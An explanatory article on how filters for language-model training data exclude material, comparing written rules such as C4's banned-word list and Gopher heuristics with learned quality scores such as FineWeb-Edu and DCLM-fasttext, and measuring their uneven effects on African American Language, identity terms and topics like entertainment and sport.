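# Explicit rules and learned weights as ways of excluding material from AI training data and human feedback

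## What is the difference between excluding by rule and excluding by learned weight?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text, most of it from the public web. Their developers discard far more text than they use. Reflection, an AI company, describes its filtering in unusual detail in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It started with 100.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web pages and had 6.7 trillion left after filtering. Much of the removed text was duplicate or junk, but filters also remove text because of its subject, its dialect or the people it mentions. Developers can do this in two quite different ways. They can write a rule, such as a list of banned words, or they can train a model to score every document and keep those with high scores.

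FineWeb-Edu, a popular filter, selects web pages by a score for educational value. Its makers had a large language model rate pages, then trained a small model to imitate the ratings. The score has no category for entertainment or any other topic. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied the filter to a cleaned web corpus and kept only the top-scoring pages. This removed about 97% of the text about entertainment, compared with 85% of the corpus as a whole. Nobody had asked for this difference, and a reader could not have worked out its size from a description of the filter.

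### Where things drop out

Developers who publish their methods describe roughly the same steps, in varying order. They first need to collect text, and many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose crawler processes about three billion pages per cycle. The crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. It prioritises addresses largely by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to the core of the web's network of links. A site that few others link to may never get in, and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) points out that this works against digitally marginalised communities. Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's staff and reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* that the organisation itself does not regard its archive as a representative sample of the web. Any before-and-after comparison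 therefore starts from text that is already skewed. Converting pages to plain text also loses material, and Reflection wrote its own software for this because the open-source tools often corrupt or drop mathematics and code.

Next, a language detector, usually a small trained classifier, predicts the language of each page, and an English-only pipeline drops every page not classified as English. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues note in *CommonLID* (2026) that detectors do worse on social media text and on non-standard varieties, even within English. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also lists unreliable detection as one reason minority dialects go missing. This step can drop a page in African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, without anyone having formed a view on AAL.

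Written rules remove much of the material early in the process. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists its rules in order. The pipeline drops addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves, or are full of common spam phrases. Together with language detection and some sentence-level checks, these rules reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates then eliminated three-quarters of the remaining documents. Another widely copied set of rules, written for DeepMind's model Gopher, checks for everyday words such as "the", "of" and "with". Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) report in *AboutMe* that pages by organisations contain fewer of these words than pages by individuals, so even this simple rule affects the two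 groups unevenly.

A quality classifier then scores each remaining document by how closely it resembles a chosen set of good examples, called the reference corpus, or by a trait such as educational value. Olmo 3's reference corpus consisted of question-and-answer collections and conversations with chatbots, so text that resembles neither is at a disadvantage, however good it is.

Mixing sets how often each surviving part of the data appears in training. Olmo 3's developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. They trained many small models on different blends of topics, fitted a regression to predict how any blend would do on their tests, and chose the blend with the best predicted results. It strongly favoured science, mathematics and software, so other topics' shares shrank. Pretraining, the long stage in which the model reads the mix, drops nothing by judgement, but a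 limited token budget can still leave text out. Beam's pretraining made 2.32 passes on average over the code in its final pool but only 0.71 over the non-English web text, so at least 29% of that web text never reached the model.

Next, raters compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer combines their labels. The developer can discard some raters or reduce their rater weight, meaning their influence on the combined label. Raters' own beliefs also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts 2022 work by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAL as toxic. Those annotators labelled toxicity rather than choosing between chatbot answers, so the finding is evidence for this step only by analogy.

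A reward model learns from the preferences to score any answer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. A way of speaking or an opinion that consistently scores low will tend to become rarer in the chatbot's output, even if it was common in the pretraining data. Finally, a guardrail classifier checks the deployed model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

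### Is the category named, and can anyone read the decision?

These cases differ in two separate ways. The first is whether the filter names the category it removes. The second is whether a person can read the criteria for removal or a model learned them from examples.

| | Readable rule | Learned function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category named | Olmo 3's blocklist of adult and spam sites | Dolma's toxicity classifier |
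| Category not named | C4's list of banned words, which removes over a third of AAL documents | The FineWeb-Edu score, which removes nearly all entertainment |

The blocklist of adult sites is a clear example of exclusion by rule. It removes any page whose address is on the list.

Toxicity classifiers have a named target, but nobody can read how they decide what matches it. The Allen Institute filtered Dolma, an earlier corpus, with a classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited that classifier in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, alongside three other filters and three guardrails. The guardrails also have named targets and decisions that nobody can read. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, uses a network of eight billion parameters to apply fourteen named categories of risk.

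A rule that excludes pages containing certain words can remove a group's writing without naming the group. When Google built the C4 corpus in 2019, it dropped every page containing a word from a list that Baack describes as focused on pornography. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted 447,032 documents in African American Language (AAL) in the corpus without this step and 280,604 with it.

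Explicit exclusion removes material by a written rule or for a named target, so a reader of the documentation can see what is meant to be removed. Implicit exclusion removes or heavily down-weights a category through a learned score that does not name it. By these definitions, only the FineWeb-Edu cell is implicit. The C4 cell is hard to classify because the filter explicitly excludes the listed words, but the loss of AAL is a side effect. The answers to the two questions therefore depend on both the filter and the category. If the category is pornography instead of AAL, C4's list moves up a row.

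Excluding by rule can also overlap with excluding by learned weight. Reflection had a language model score thousands of sample pages from 0 to 4, then searched simple candidate rules for the most efficient ones, measured by the rise in the average score of the remaining text divided by the fraction of tokens removed. Its engineers looked at what each leading candidate would delete, chose one, sometimes adjusted its threshold, and repeated the search. Anyone can read the resulting rules, but the search used a learned score to find them, and the case for any particular threshold rests largely on that score.

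### Cut-offs, weights and counting what survives

Developers can use a document's score as a hard cut-off or a soft weight. A hard cut-off keeps every document above a chosen value and removes every document below it. That value varies widely. Lucy and colleagues list language-detection cut-offs ranging from 0.50 for Meta's LLaMA to 0.99 for C4, though the two used different detectors. A soft weight changes how often a document appears. GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page had some chance of being included. Many pipelines now combine the two methods. One example curve in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of documents by quality and repeats the top 5% seven times. A page that appears once in such a mix has a seventh of the weight of a page in the top 5%.

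A soft weight close enough to zero has much the same effect as a deletion. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of topics that would produce the best results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The best mix they found cut sports and fitness from 7.3% of the text to 0.1%. In a training set of 30 billion tokens, that leaves roughly 30 million tokens of sport out of the 14.6 billion in the original 200-billion-token corpus, or about one in 500. A model trained on so little text about a subject can learn almost nothing about it. Someone searching the data for a football report would still find one, though, and might conclude that sport had not been reduced. The reduction is visible here because sport is a named category and its weight appears in a published table. If a quality score had produced the same weight, no table would have shown the reduction until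 somebody sorted the pages by topic.

Two numbers make such losses comparable. The retention rate is the share of a category's documents or tokens that survives a filter. The retention ratio is that rate divided by the rate for another category or the whole corpus.

The corpus held 200 billion tokens, of which 8.1%, or 16.2 billion, were entertainment. The filter kept 30 billion tokens, of which 1.6%, or 0.48 billion, were entertainment. The retention rate was therefore about 3% for entertainment (0.48 ÷ 16.2) and 15% for the whole corpus (30 ÷ 200). The retention ratio is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2, so an entertainment token was a fifth as likely to be kept as the average token. When the comparison is with the whole corpus, dividing the category's share after filtering by its share before is a quicker way to get the same ratio (1.6 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 0.2).

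C4's word list kept 63% of AAL documents and 92% of all documents, a ratio of 0.68. The retention rates are needed as well as the ratio, because a filter that kept 90% of all documents and 18% of entertainment would have the same 0.2 ratio as FineWeb-Edu but leave six times as much entertainment in place.

They also depend on how well someone has labelled the category, and the labels for AAL are unreliable. Deas and colleagues found their AAL documents with an automatic detector, then had three AAL speakers check a sample from C4. The speakers saw features of AAL in fewer than half of the texts at every level of the detector's confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 63% therefore applies to documents that the detector classified as AAL, and the rate for natural AAL writing could be higher or lower.

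### What an auditor can read off

Someone auditing a written rule can see what it targets and work out by hand whether it would remove a given page, but can't see its side effects just by reading it. The standard Gopher-style rules about word length, symbols and common words appear aimed at garbage, and they don't mention mathematics or programming. When Reflection tested them on the technical web text in its own finished mixture, it found that they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of the three technical areas, about 1.8 trillion in all. Once someone notices such a loss, a rule makes it easy to trace, because each missing page can be matched to a specific word or threshold.

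With a learned detector for a named target, the auditor can read what the developer meant to remove but not the boundary between what the detector flags and what it passes. Stranisci and colleagues took sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged and compared those mentioning transgender people with those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's guardrail, Qwen3Guard, flagged 68.3% of the former and 43.6% of the latter. A list of harm categories does not reveal such a gap, and neither does a list of words. The sexual-vocabulary blocklist in the same audit flagged 76.8% and 48.5%, respectively. The differences between the groups are informative, but because some filter had already flagged every sentence in the comparison, the percentages don't indicate how often such sentences get flagged on the web at large.

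An auditor cannot tell from a quality score what the filter targets or what side effects it has. The documentation may name the trait that raises the score, the reference corpus and the cut-off. From "educational value" a reader might guess that the filter would reduce entertainment, though hardly by how much, and would probably not guess that religion's share of the text would rise from 4.8% to 8.1%, as it did in the same experiment. Having the classifier helps only because the auditor can run it, since its parameters do not describe what it removes. The auditor has to sort a sample of pages by category, score them and count how many pass, which requires access to the unfiltered text.

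## What do written rules remove, and who can see it?

Outsiders can measure a written rule's side effects only if they have the pages from before it was applied, and they rarely do. Google's C4 corpus is the best-documented exception, because its word list, its code and the web crawl it was built from were all public.

### What the rules test

Most written rules test a page's form rather than its subject. Developers use them to remove menus, keyword spam and other text that nobody wrote to be read. DeepMind's researchers published the most widely copied set in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher. They wanted "simple, easily understood heuristic filters" that would keep the potential for bias low. A page that fails any test is removed. The table shows the main limits, including two that are spelled out in later reproductions of the rules. The last column gives illustrative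 examples of harmless text that could plausibly fail.

| What the rule measures | The page goes if | Harmless text at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | it has fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words | a short poem, or a long novel on one page |
| Average word length | the average is under 3 or over 10 characters | a list of chemical names |
| Symbols | it has more than one hash sign, or more than one ellipsis, per ten words | posts full of hashtags |
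| Line beginnings | over 90% of lines start with a bullet point | a packing list |
| Line endings | over 30% of lines end in an ellipsis | a page of article previews |
| Letters | a fifth or more of its "words" contain no letter | a table of football results |
| Common words | it contains fewer than two from a short list | a glossary |

Gopher's developers also removed pages that repeat the same words or phrases too much. They suspected that repetitive training text was part of the reason language models tend to repeat themselves. When Lucy and colleagues ran a reproduction of Gopher's rules, the repetition rules caught 13% of pages and the symbol rule caught about 0.14%.

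The common-word test removes pages that lack words like "the" and "of". Fluent English contains such words whatever its subject, so a page without them is probably gibberish, boilerplate or text whose language the detector misidentified. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a corpus covering many languages, made a new list for each one. German has several words for "the", including "der", "die" and "das", so the lists included every word above a set frequency instead of a fixed number of words. For some languages, the reference text, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English that many of the most frequent words were English. *FineWeb2* corrected this; otherwise, the rule could have favoured pages with English mixed in. Anyone who knew the language could spot the error by reading the list.

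Address blocklists filter pages by site rather than by text, so they remove harmless pages on listed sites and keep explicit pages on unlisted ones. Site owners can check whether a public list includes their site, but may not learn how it was added. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They note that the developers of RefinedWeb, the corpus used to train the Falcon models, compiled their address list semi-automatically.

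A word blocklist removes material based on its text, but it checks only for single words or phrases. Its effect depends on how many matches trigger removal and how much text is then removed. C4's developers chose the strictest setting for both, removing the whole page after a single match.

### C4's banned words

The list is called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Its compilers meant it to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a false match hides only one suggestion. When Google's researchers reused it to remove offensive language from training data, each false match removed a whole document. The list includes "porn" and "sex", a slur for gay men, and a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves.

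Google released the scripts for building C4 but not the dataset itself, and running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, built and published three versions from the same April 2019 crawl. The first used only the language filter, the second used every rule except the word list, and the third used every rule. The last two differ only in the word list, so any page in the second but not the third must have contained a listed word.

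The list removed 30 million documents, which made up 8% of the total but held 21% of the tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The average removed document had about 1,400 tokens and the average surviving one about 430, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The rule therefore removed a disproportionate share of long texts on any subject, which would be hard to guess from reading the list.

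Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. Most of the list's terms are sexual, but by this measure most of the pages it removed were not. Some of those pages may still have been offensive in other ways.

The researchers then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each, they calculated pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often a mention and a removal occur together than they would if unrelated. Words for sexual orientations, including "gay", "lesbian" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association with removal. This measure ranks the terms but does not give the share of pages mentioning each term that were removed. The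 researchers also read a small sample of 50 removed documents. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, several of them about same-sex marriage or dating. So in this sample the list mostly removed what its users wanted removed, but a sizeable minority of the documents were ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

For the dialect results, which are starker, Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model that other researchers had built from US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The model estimates how closely a text's vocabulary matches the tweets of different ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues gave each document the label with the highest probability.

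| Label | Share removed by the word list |
| --- | --- |
| African American Language (AAL) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| Mainstream English | 6.2% |

The retention ratio between AAL and Mainstream English was therefore 58 ÷ 93.8, or about 0.62.

Deas and colleagues used the same detector in 2025 and found a retention rate of 63% for AAL, close to the 58% here. They found that AAL made up 0.11% of documents without the list and 0.07% with it. AAL was already very rare in the text that reached this step, so removing the list would have fixed only a small part of the shortage.

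Deas and colleagues also asked whether the AAL that remained after filtering was the same kind of AAL. A second classifier counted 17 grammatical features, such as the habitual "be" in "he be driving". The list made all of them less frequent, but not equally. Without the list, the most common feature was the zero copula, the missing "is" in "he running". With the list, it was far less common, and the order of the most frequent features changed. No entry on the list concerns grammar. The likely explanation is that people who write "he running" online also tend to use listed words, so filtering for those words removes their grammar too. Deas and colleagues suggest that the loss may vary by region and class, for instance affecting Southern or working-class speakers more, though they did not measure this.

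The list partly worked. The three AAL speakers working with Deas and colleagues also rated texts from both versions, and they considered fewer texts in the filtered version inappropriate for a language model to generate. They still found 28.9% of the AAL texts that passed the filter inappropriate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Many of these contained listed words with asterisks or altered spellings, which an exact match misses. The percentages are unreliable because the raters agreed little on appropriateness and no better than chance on stereotypes.

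The same list affects other groups too. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran it over samples of a 2024 crawl, dropping single sentences instead of whole pages. They matched names in the text to a database of people, sorted by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3.0% and 1.6% for women and men of post-colonial origin. A second list, drawn from research on hate speech, removed under 1% of mentions in every group, and the share was highest for post-colonial women. The choice of words changes which groups are removed most, even when both lists have the same general aim. These results cover people prominent enough to appear in Wikipedia, so they may not hold for everyone else.

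Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using word blocklists on web text. They argued that whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and where, and that hateful writing often contains no banned word. The team behind *BLOOM* (2022), an open multilingual model, cited the C4 finding as a warning about automated filtering. The developers of *Dolma* (2024) kept all of Gopher's rules but only one of C4's, which removes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. The evidence they gave was performance in trials with small models, where that one rule did better than the full C4 set, and adding Gopher's rules did better still.

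Google's list contained words rather than people. Outsiders could measure its effect on AAL because they had the list and could turn it off without changing anything else. For Gopher, DeepMind instead removed explicit pages with Google's SafeSearch, which combines various signals from the web. SafeSearch may have been better or worse for AAL than the word list, but outsiders can't compare the two without the filter and the original pages.

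### Named topics with learned boundaries

Like Dolma's toxicity classifier, SafeSearch has a named target, but readers can't inspect the boundary between what it removes and what it keeps. Developers increasingly want this kind of filter for dangerous knowledge, which is hard to pick out by vocabulary alone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. For safety, they used a stand-in, the related but less hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that comes with a collection of scientific papers.

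Their filter starts with a word list. They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and then check each term again for relevance. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags a document only if it contains at least two of these terms, so the rule is more lenient than C4's. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then scores each flagged document in chunks and removes the document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

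The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the list catches. It removed 8.42% of the web documents in the main training stage, or roughly 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. Adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.0105, low enough to remove a document on slight suspicion, reduced the share removed in the final stage to 4.96%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced it to 2.02%. All these versions have the same declared target, so somebody who knew only that the developers had filtered out hazardous biology could not tell whether 2% or 9% of the documents had been removed.

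The word list was not enough on its own because it also caught many harmless documents. In a test that included web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it caught were targets (its precision). The test contained many hazardous papers and many deliberately difficult lookalikes, so the precision on ordinary web text could be quite different.

Even with the classifier, the filter removed harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues printed two randomly chosen removals from each source, using the version with the classifier. These include a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmers' discussion of how to protect software from reverse engineering, which has no visible connection to biology. The filter also removed a set of French translation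 exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring. The researchers suggest that the classifier's English-only training may explain such cases. Most removals came from scientific papers, including a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease. The researchers think their false-positive rate is probably high, but there are too few examples to estimate it.

These losses barely showed in their benchmark scores. The average score on four general tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter throughout, and 57.9% when the classifier reviewed the final stage. On WMDP-Bio questions asked without answer options, the strong filter cut the score from 36% to 24%, about the level of guessing. These results are good evidence that the filter removed its target without broad damage, but much weaker evidence that it removed nothing else of value, since none of the four tests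 would reveal that a model had read less about the pandemic's effect on sport or oil. The researchers warn of effects that standard benchmarks would miss. They withheld the filtered documents as a precaution but published the filtering code, so a reader with enough computing power could investigate further.

Part of the loss comes from deleting whole documents because of a few passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing individual tokens instead. They targeted medicine, as a safe substitute for dangerous subjects, and wanted to keep the neighbouring field, biology.

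The written definition of "medical" largely follows the topics in existing medical exams. It includes symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and healthcare policy. A reader can see these choices and object to them. It is less clear how the definition applies to an actual sentence, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

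To draw that line, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. A second model described each feature in words, and a third picked out the medical ones, of which about 600 remained after quality checks. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. The label then extended to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this process over a whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels. Its output differed from the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

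A classifier for whole documents, built for comparison, marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical by the token-level labels. Deleting those documents would therefore remove as much other text as medical text. It would also leave medical passages in other documents, since only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. These figures come from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, and the share of medical text is probably lower on the web at large.

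In tests on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects did not fall. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering did. But stricter thresholds made models worse in all areas, and Rathi and Radford still call the method "a blunt instrument". The classifier finds text about medicine, which only approximates the text that makes a model good at medicine.

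Token filtering also makes the exclusion harder to notice. When asked how adults get botulism, one filtered model gave a fluent answer about bullying, peer pressure and social media, with no hint that anything was missing from its training. An auditor who counted documents would find none missing. One version of the method replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which leaves visible gaps in the text. The other leaves the text intact, and the model still receives the medical words as context but is not trained to predict them. An auditor would then need the token labels or the classifier to discover what had been excluded.

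## How does a quality score exclude a category it never names?

The filters for biology and medicine started from a description of what should go. A quality classifier starts from examples of what should stay, and a web page survives by resembling them more than other pages do. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, lay out the usual procedure:

1. The developer chooses a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, books or a collection of chatbot answers.
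2. Software turns each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in these experiments), so that similar texts get similar numbers. The developer then trains a classifier on equal amounts of reference text and ordinary web text to tell one from the other.
3. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the page came from the reference corpus.
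4. The developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction, for example the top 10%, and discards the rest.

The developer's view of quality enters through the reference corpus and, less obviously, through the web pages it is compared with, which all serve as bad examples. No step checks whether a page is accurate, well written or useful. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) use a reference corpus of exam questions, instructions with model answers, conversations with GPT-4 and text based on Wikipedia. Their bad examples are random web pages, on the stated assumption that these are mostly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise". A well-informed but chatty blog post in that sample therefore counts against similar posts.

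### The score as a ratio

Some probability theory explains why text unlike the reference corpus scores low whatever its merit. Let p_ref(x) and p_web(x) be the probabilities of drawing a page like x from the reference corpus and from the web. The classifier trains on equal numbers from each, so among the training examples that look like x, the proportion from the reference corpus is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x).

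A perfect classifier would output exactly s(x), and a real one estimates it. Statisticians call r(x) a density ratio. Since s(x) rises whenever r(x) does, ranking pages by score means ranking them by how much more common their kind is in the reference corpus than on the web. Here is an invented example with four kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of the web | Share of the reference corpus | Ratio | Score |
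| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedia articles | 5% | 50% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Explanatory blog posts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| Everything else | 55% | 9% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Football match reports | 10% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Match reports score lowest, and a filter that kept 90% of the web would remove all of them, even though no rule mentions football. The formula doesn't measure merit, so a superb match report scores higher than a dull one only if it shares more features with the reference corpus.

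Some real match reports look more like encyclopedia articles than others. But the average ratio across a category's web pages always equals the category's share of the reference corpus divided by its share of the web, which here is 0.1. If the cut-off is a ratio of 2, at most 5% of match reports can pass, because a larger share would push the average above 0.1. This limit assumes a perfect classifier, and a real one can score pages too high or too low.

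The blog posts in the table make up 40% of the reference corpus, yet a filter that kept the top 5% of the web would remove them all, because they are nearly as common on the web as in the reference corpus.

Nait Saada and colleagues found this when they trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with increasing strictness, using several reference corpora. As the filtering became stricter, the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, generally rose. If the filters had worked by collecting text like the reference corpus, the models should also have become better at predicting that corpus. For every reference corpus except ARC-Easy's own questions, they improved at first and then got worse. For two of the corpora, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference corpus worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

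To find out why, the researchers divided one of these corpora, the knowledge-heavy KnowledgePile, into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and sharply worse at predicting the bottom tenth. In a lay summary of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* for the machine-learning conference ICML, they write that the filter "unintentionally removes parts of the reference dataset", though what it actually removes is web text that resembles those parts.

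They consider this an advantage, since reference documents that look like ordinary web text are probably worse. Extra training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a larger model's ARC-Easy score, while extra training on the whole collection didn't. In another experiment, they used a first filter to build a reference corpus large enough to train on directly, then used that corpus as the reference for a second classifier that ranked web text. A model trained on the corpus itself scored 50.1%, and a model trained on the top 1% of the ranked web text scored 53.8%.

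These results are good evidence that the discarded text was less useful for answering science questions, but much weaker evidence about its value for anything else. They also mean that a developer who names only the reference corpus has not fully described what the filter scores highly.

### GPT-3, DCLM-fasttext and FineWeb-Edu

Developers have changed their minds about what good text looks like. GPT-3's developers used a classifier of this kind in 2020, when developers usually took edited sources as their examples of good writing. Meta used Wikipedia as the reference corpus for LLaMA, and Google used Wikipedia and books for PaLM. GPT-3's filter gave low-scoring pages a chance of being kept by drawing random numbers from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are very large.

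DCLM-fasttext, from a 2024 project that compared ways of selecting training data, has a hard cut-off and a very different reference corpus, made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The rest comes from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it is fast enough to run on trillions of tokens.

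FineWeb-Edu scores pages with a classifier trained to predict the ratings, from 0 to 5, that Meta's Llama 3 gave to a sample of pages, and the usual cut-off is 3. The density-ratio formula doesn't describe this filter directly because it has no reference corpus. But the filter also removes the pages that rank lowest on learned features, so a category can disappear in the same way if its pages tend to lack the features that Llama rated highly.

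The wording of a scoring scale does not alone determine which categories a filter reduces. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, built a Romanian filter with the same educational scale as an English one. Food and dining made up a similar share of the unfiltered text in both languages, but the Romanian filter increased that share and the English filter reduced it. The Romanian filter learned from Gemma 3 and the English one from Llama 3, and the pages may differ too, so it's hard to say which difference caused the opposite results.

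### How strict filters magnify small differences

A category can lose most of its pages without scoring very low. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that a small category has the same spread as everything else but an average half a standard deviation lower. This difference is mild, since a random page from the category would still outscore one from outside it 36% of the time.

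If the filter keeps the top 10% of all pages, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the general average and 1.78 above the category's own average. Only 3.7% of a normal distribution lies that far above its mean, so the category's retention rate is 3.7% and its retention ratio is 3.7 ÷ 10 = 0.37. The table gives the same calculation for other cut-offs and for a category that scores a full standard deviation lower.

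| Share of all pages kept | Share of the category kept, if half a standard deviation lower | Retention ratio | Retention ratio, if a full standard deviation lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The ratio falls because the category's bell curve drops faster than the general one at high scores. At z standard deviations above the general average, the category's curve is e^(−0.5z − 0.125) times as high as the general one, a factor that shrinks as z grows. If a developer goes from keeping half the pages to keeping one in a hundred, the category's share of the surviving text drops from 62% of its original level to 24%, even though the classifier gives every page the same score as before.

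Real scores don't follow a bell curve. Those that Turki and colleagues examined bunch near zero, with a long tail of higher values. This has a limited effect, because which pages pass a cut-off depends only on their order, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that order. The assumption of equal spread matters more. If the category's scores were 1.5 times as spread out, with the same lower average, its retention ratio would be 0.74 when the filter kept the top half and about 3 when it kept the top 1%. Such a category contains many poor pages and a few outstanding ones, so a strict filter keeps a disproportionate share of it. An average score is therefore not enough to tell whether a filter excludes a category, and the calculation has to use the actual cut-off.

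### The mixture nobody set

Measuring how quality filters affect subject matter requires first sorting web pages by subject. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer to do this. They reviewed existing web directories and advertising categories, drafted their own categories, and revised them after seeing how a large language model applied them to real pages. They settled on 24 topics, such as health or religion, and 24 formats, such as news article or user review. Each page gets one topic and one format, which makes 576 possible pairs. A page's topic does little to predict its format. When the researchers had an algorithm group the pages instead, the groups mostly followed topic and barely reflected format.

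Labelling the whole corpus with the large model would have cost too much, so the researchers trained small classifiers to imitate it. On pages where the large model was confident, the small classifiers agreed with it about 94% of the time on topic and 92% on format. The researchers then labelled 200 billion tokens of web text, ran the quality filters FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext on the same text, and compared the proportions of each topic and format before and after filtering. They call the proportions after filtering the implicit domain mixture, because the filter produces them without anyone setting them.

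| Category | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Education and jobs | 5.5% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
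| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

FineWeb-Edu kept only about 3% of the entertainment text but 56% of the science text, counting the 29 billion tokens that the model needed for training. If scores behaved as in the bell-curve example, entertainment pages would need to score only about 0.85 standard deviations below average to have a survival rate that low. An entertainment page would still outscore a randomly chosen page more than a quarter of the time.

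DCLM-fasttext kept about 16% of entertainment text, slightly more than its average for all text. For games, comment sections, creative writing, and education and jobs, one of the two filters also raised the category's share of the data while the other lowered it. DCLM-fasttext's reference corpus probably explains some of this, since it contains forum answers and chatbot conversations, which resemble comment sections more than encyclopedias. Developers describe both filters as selecting for quality, so a reader can't tell from that description which one would remove entertainment.

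The researchers then measured how much of each filter's benefit came only from changing the proportions of topics and formats. They drew random pages in the filter's proportions, ignoring the quality scores within each category, and trained a model of about 1.4 billion parameters on them. A model trained without any quality filter averaged 51.6% on nine tests. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu raised the average to 54.2%, and random pages in the same proportions raised it to 53.8%, or 84% of the gain. Filtering with DCLM-fasttext raised it to 55.1%, and random pages in the same proportions raised it to 52.8%, or 35% of the gain.

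These percentages are rough. FineWeb-Edu's whole gain was 2.6 points, so a half-point change in the result for random pages would move the 84% by about 19 percentage points. The difference between the filters is still large enough to take seriously. Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit on these tests seems to come from changing the mix of topics and formats, while most of DCLM-fasttext's seems to come from choosing particular pages within each category.

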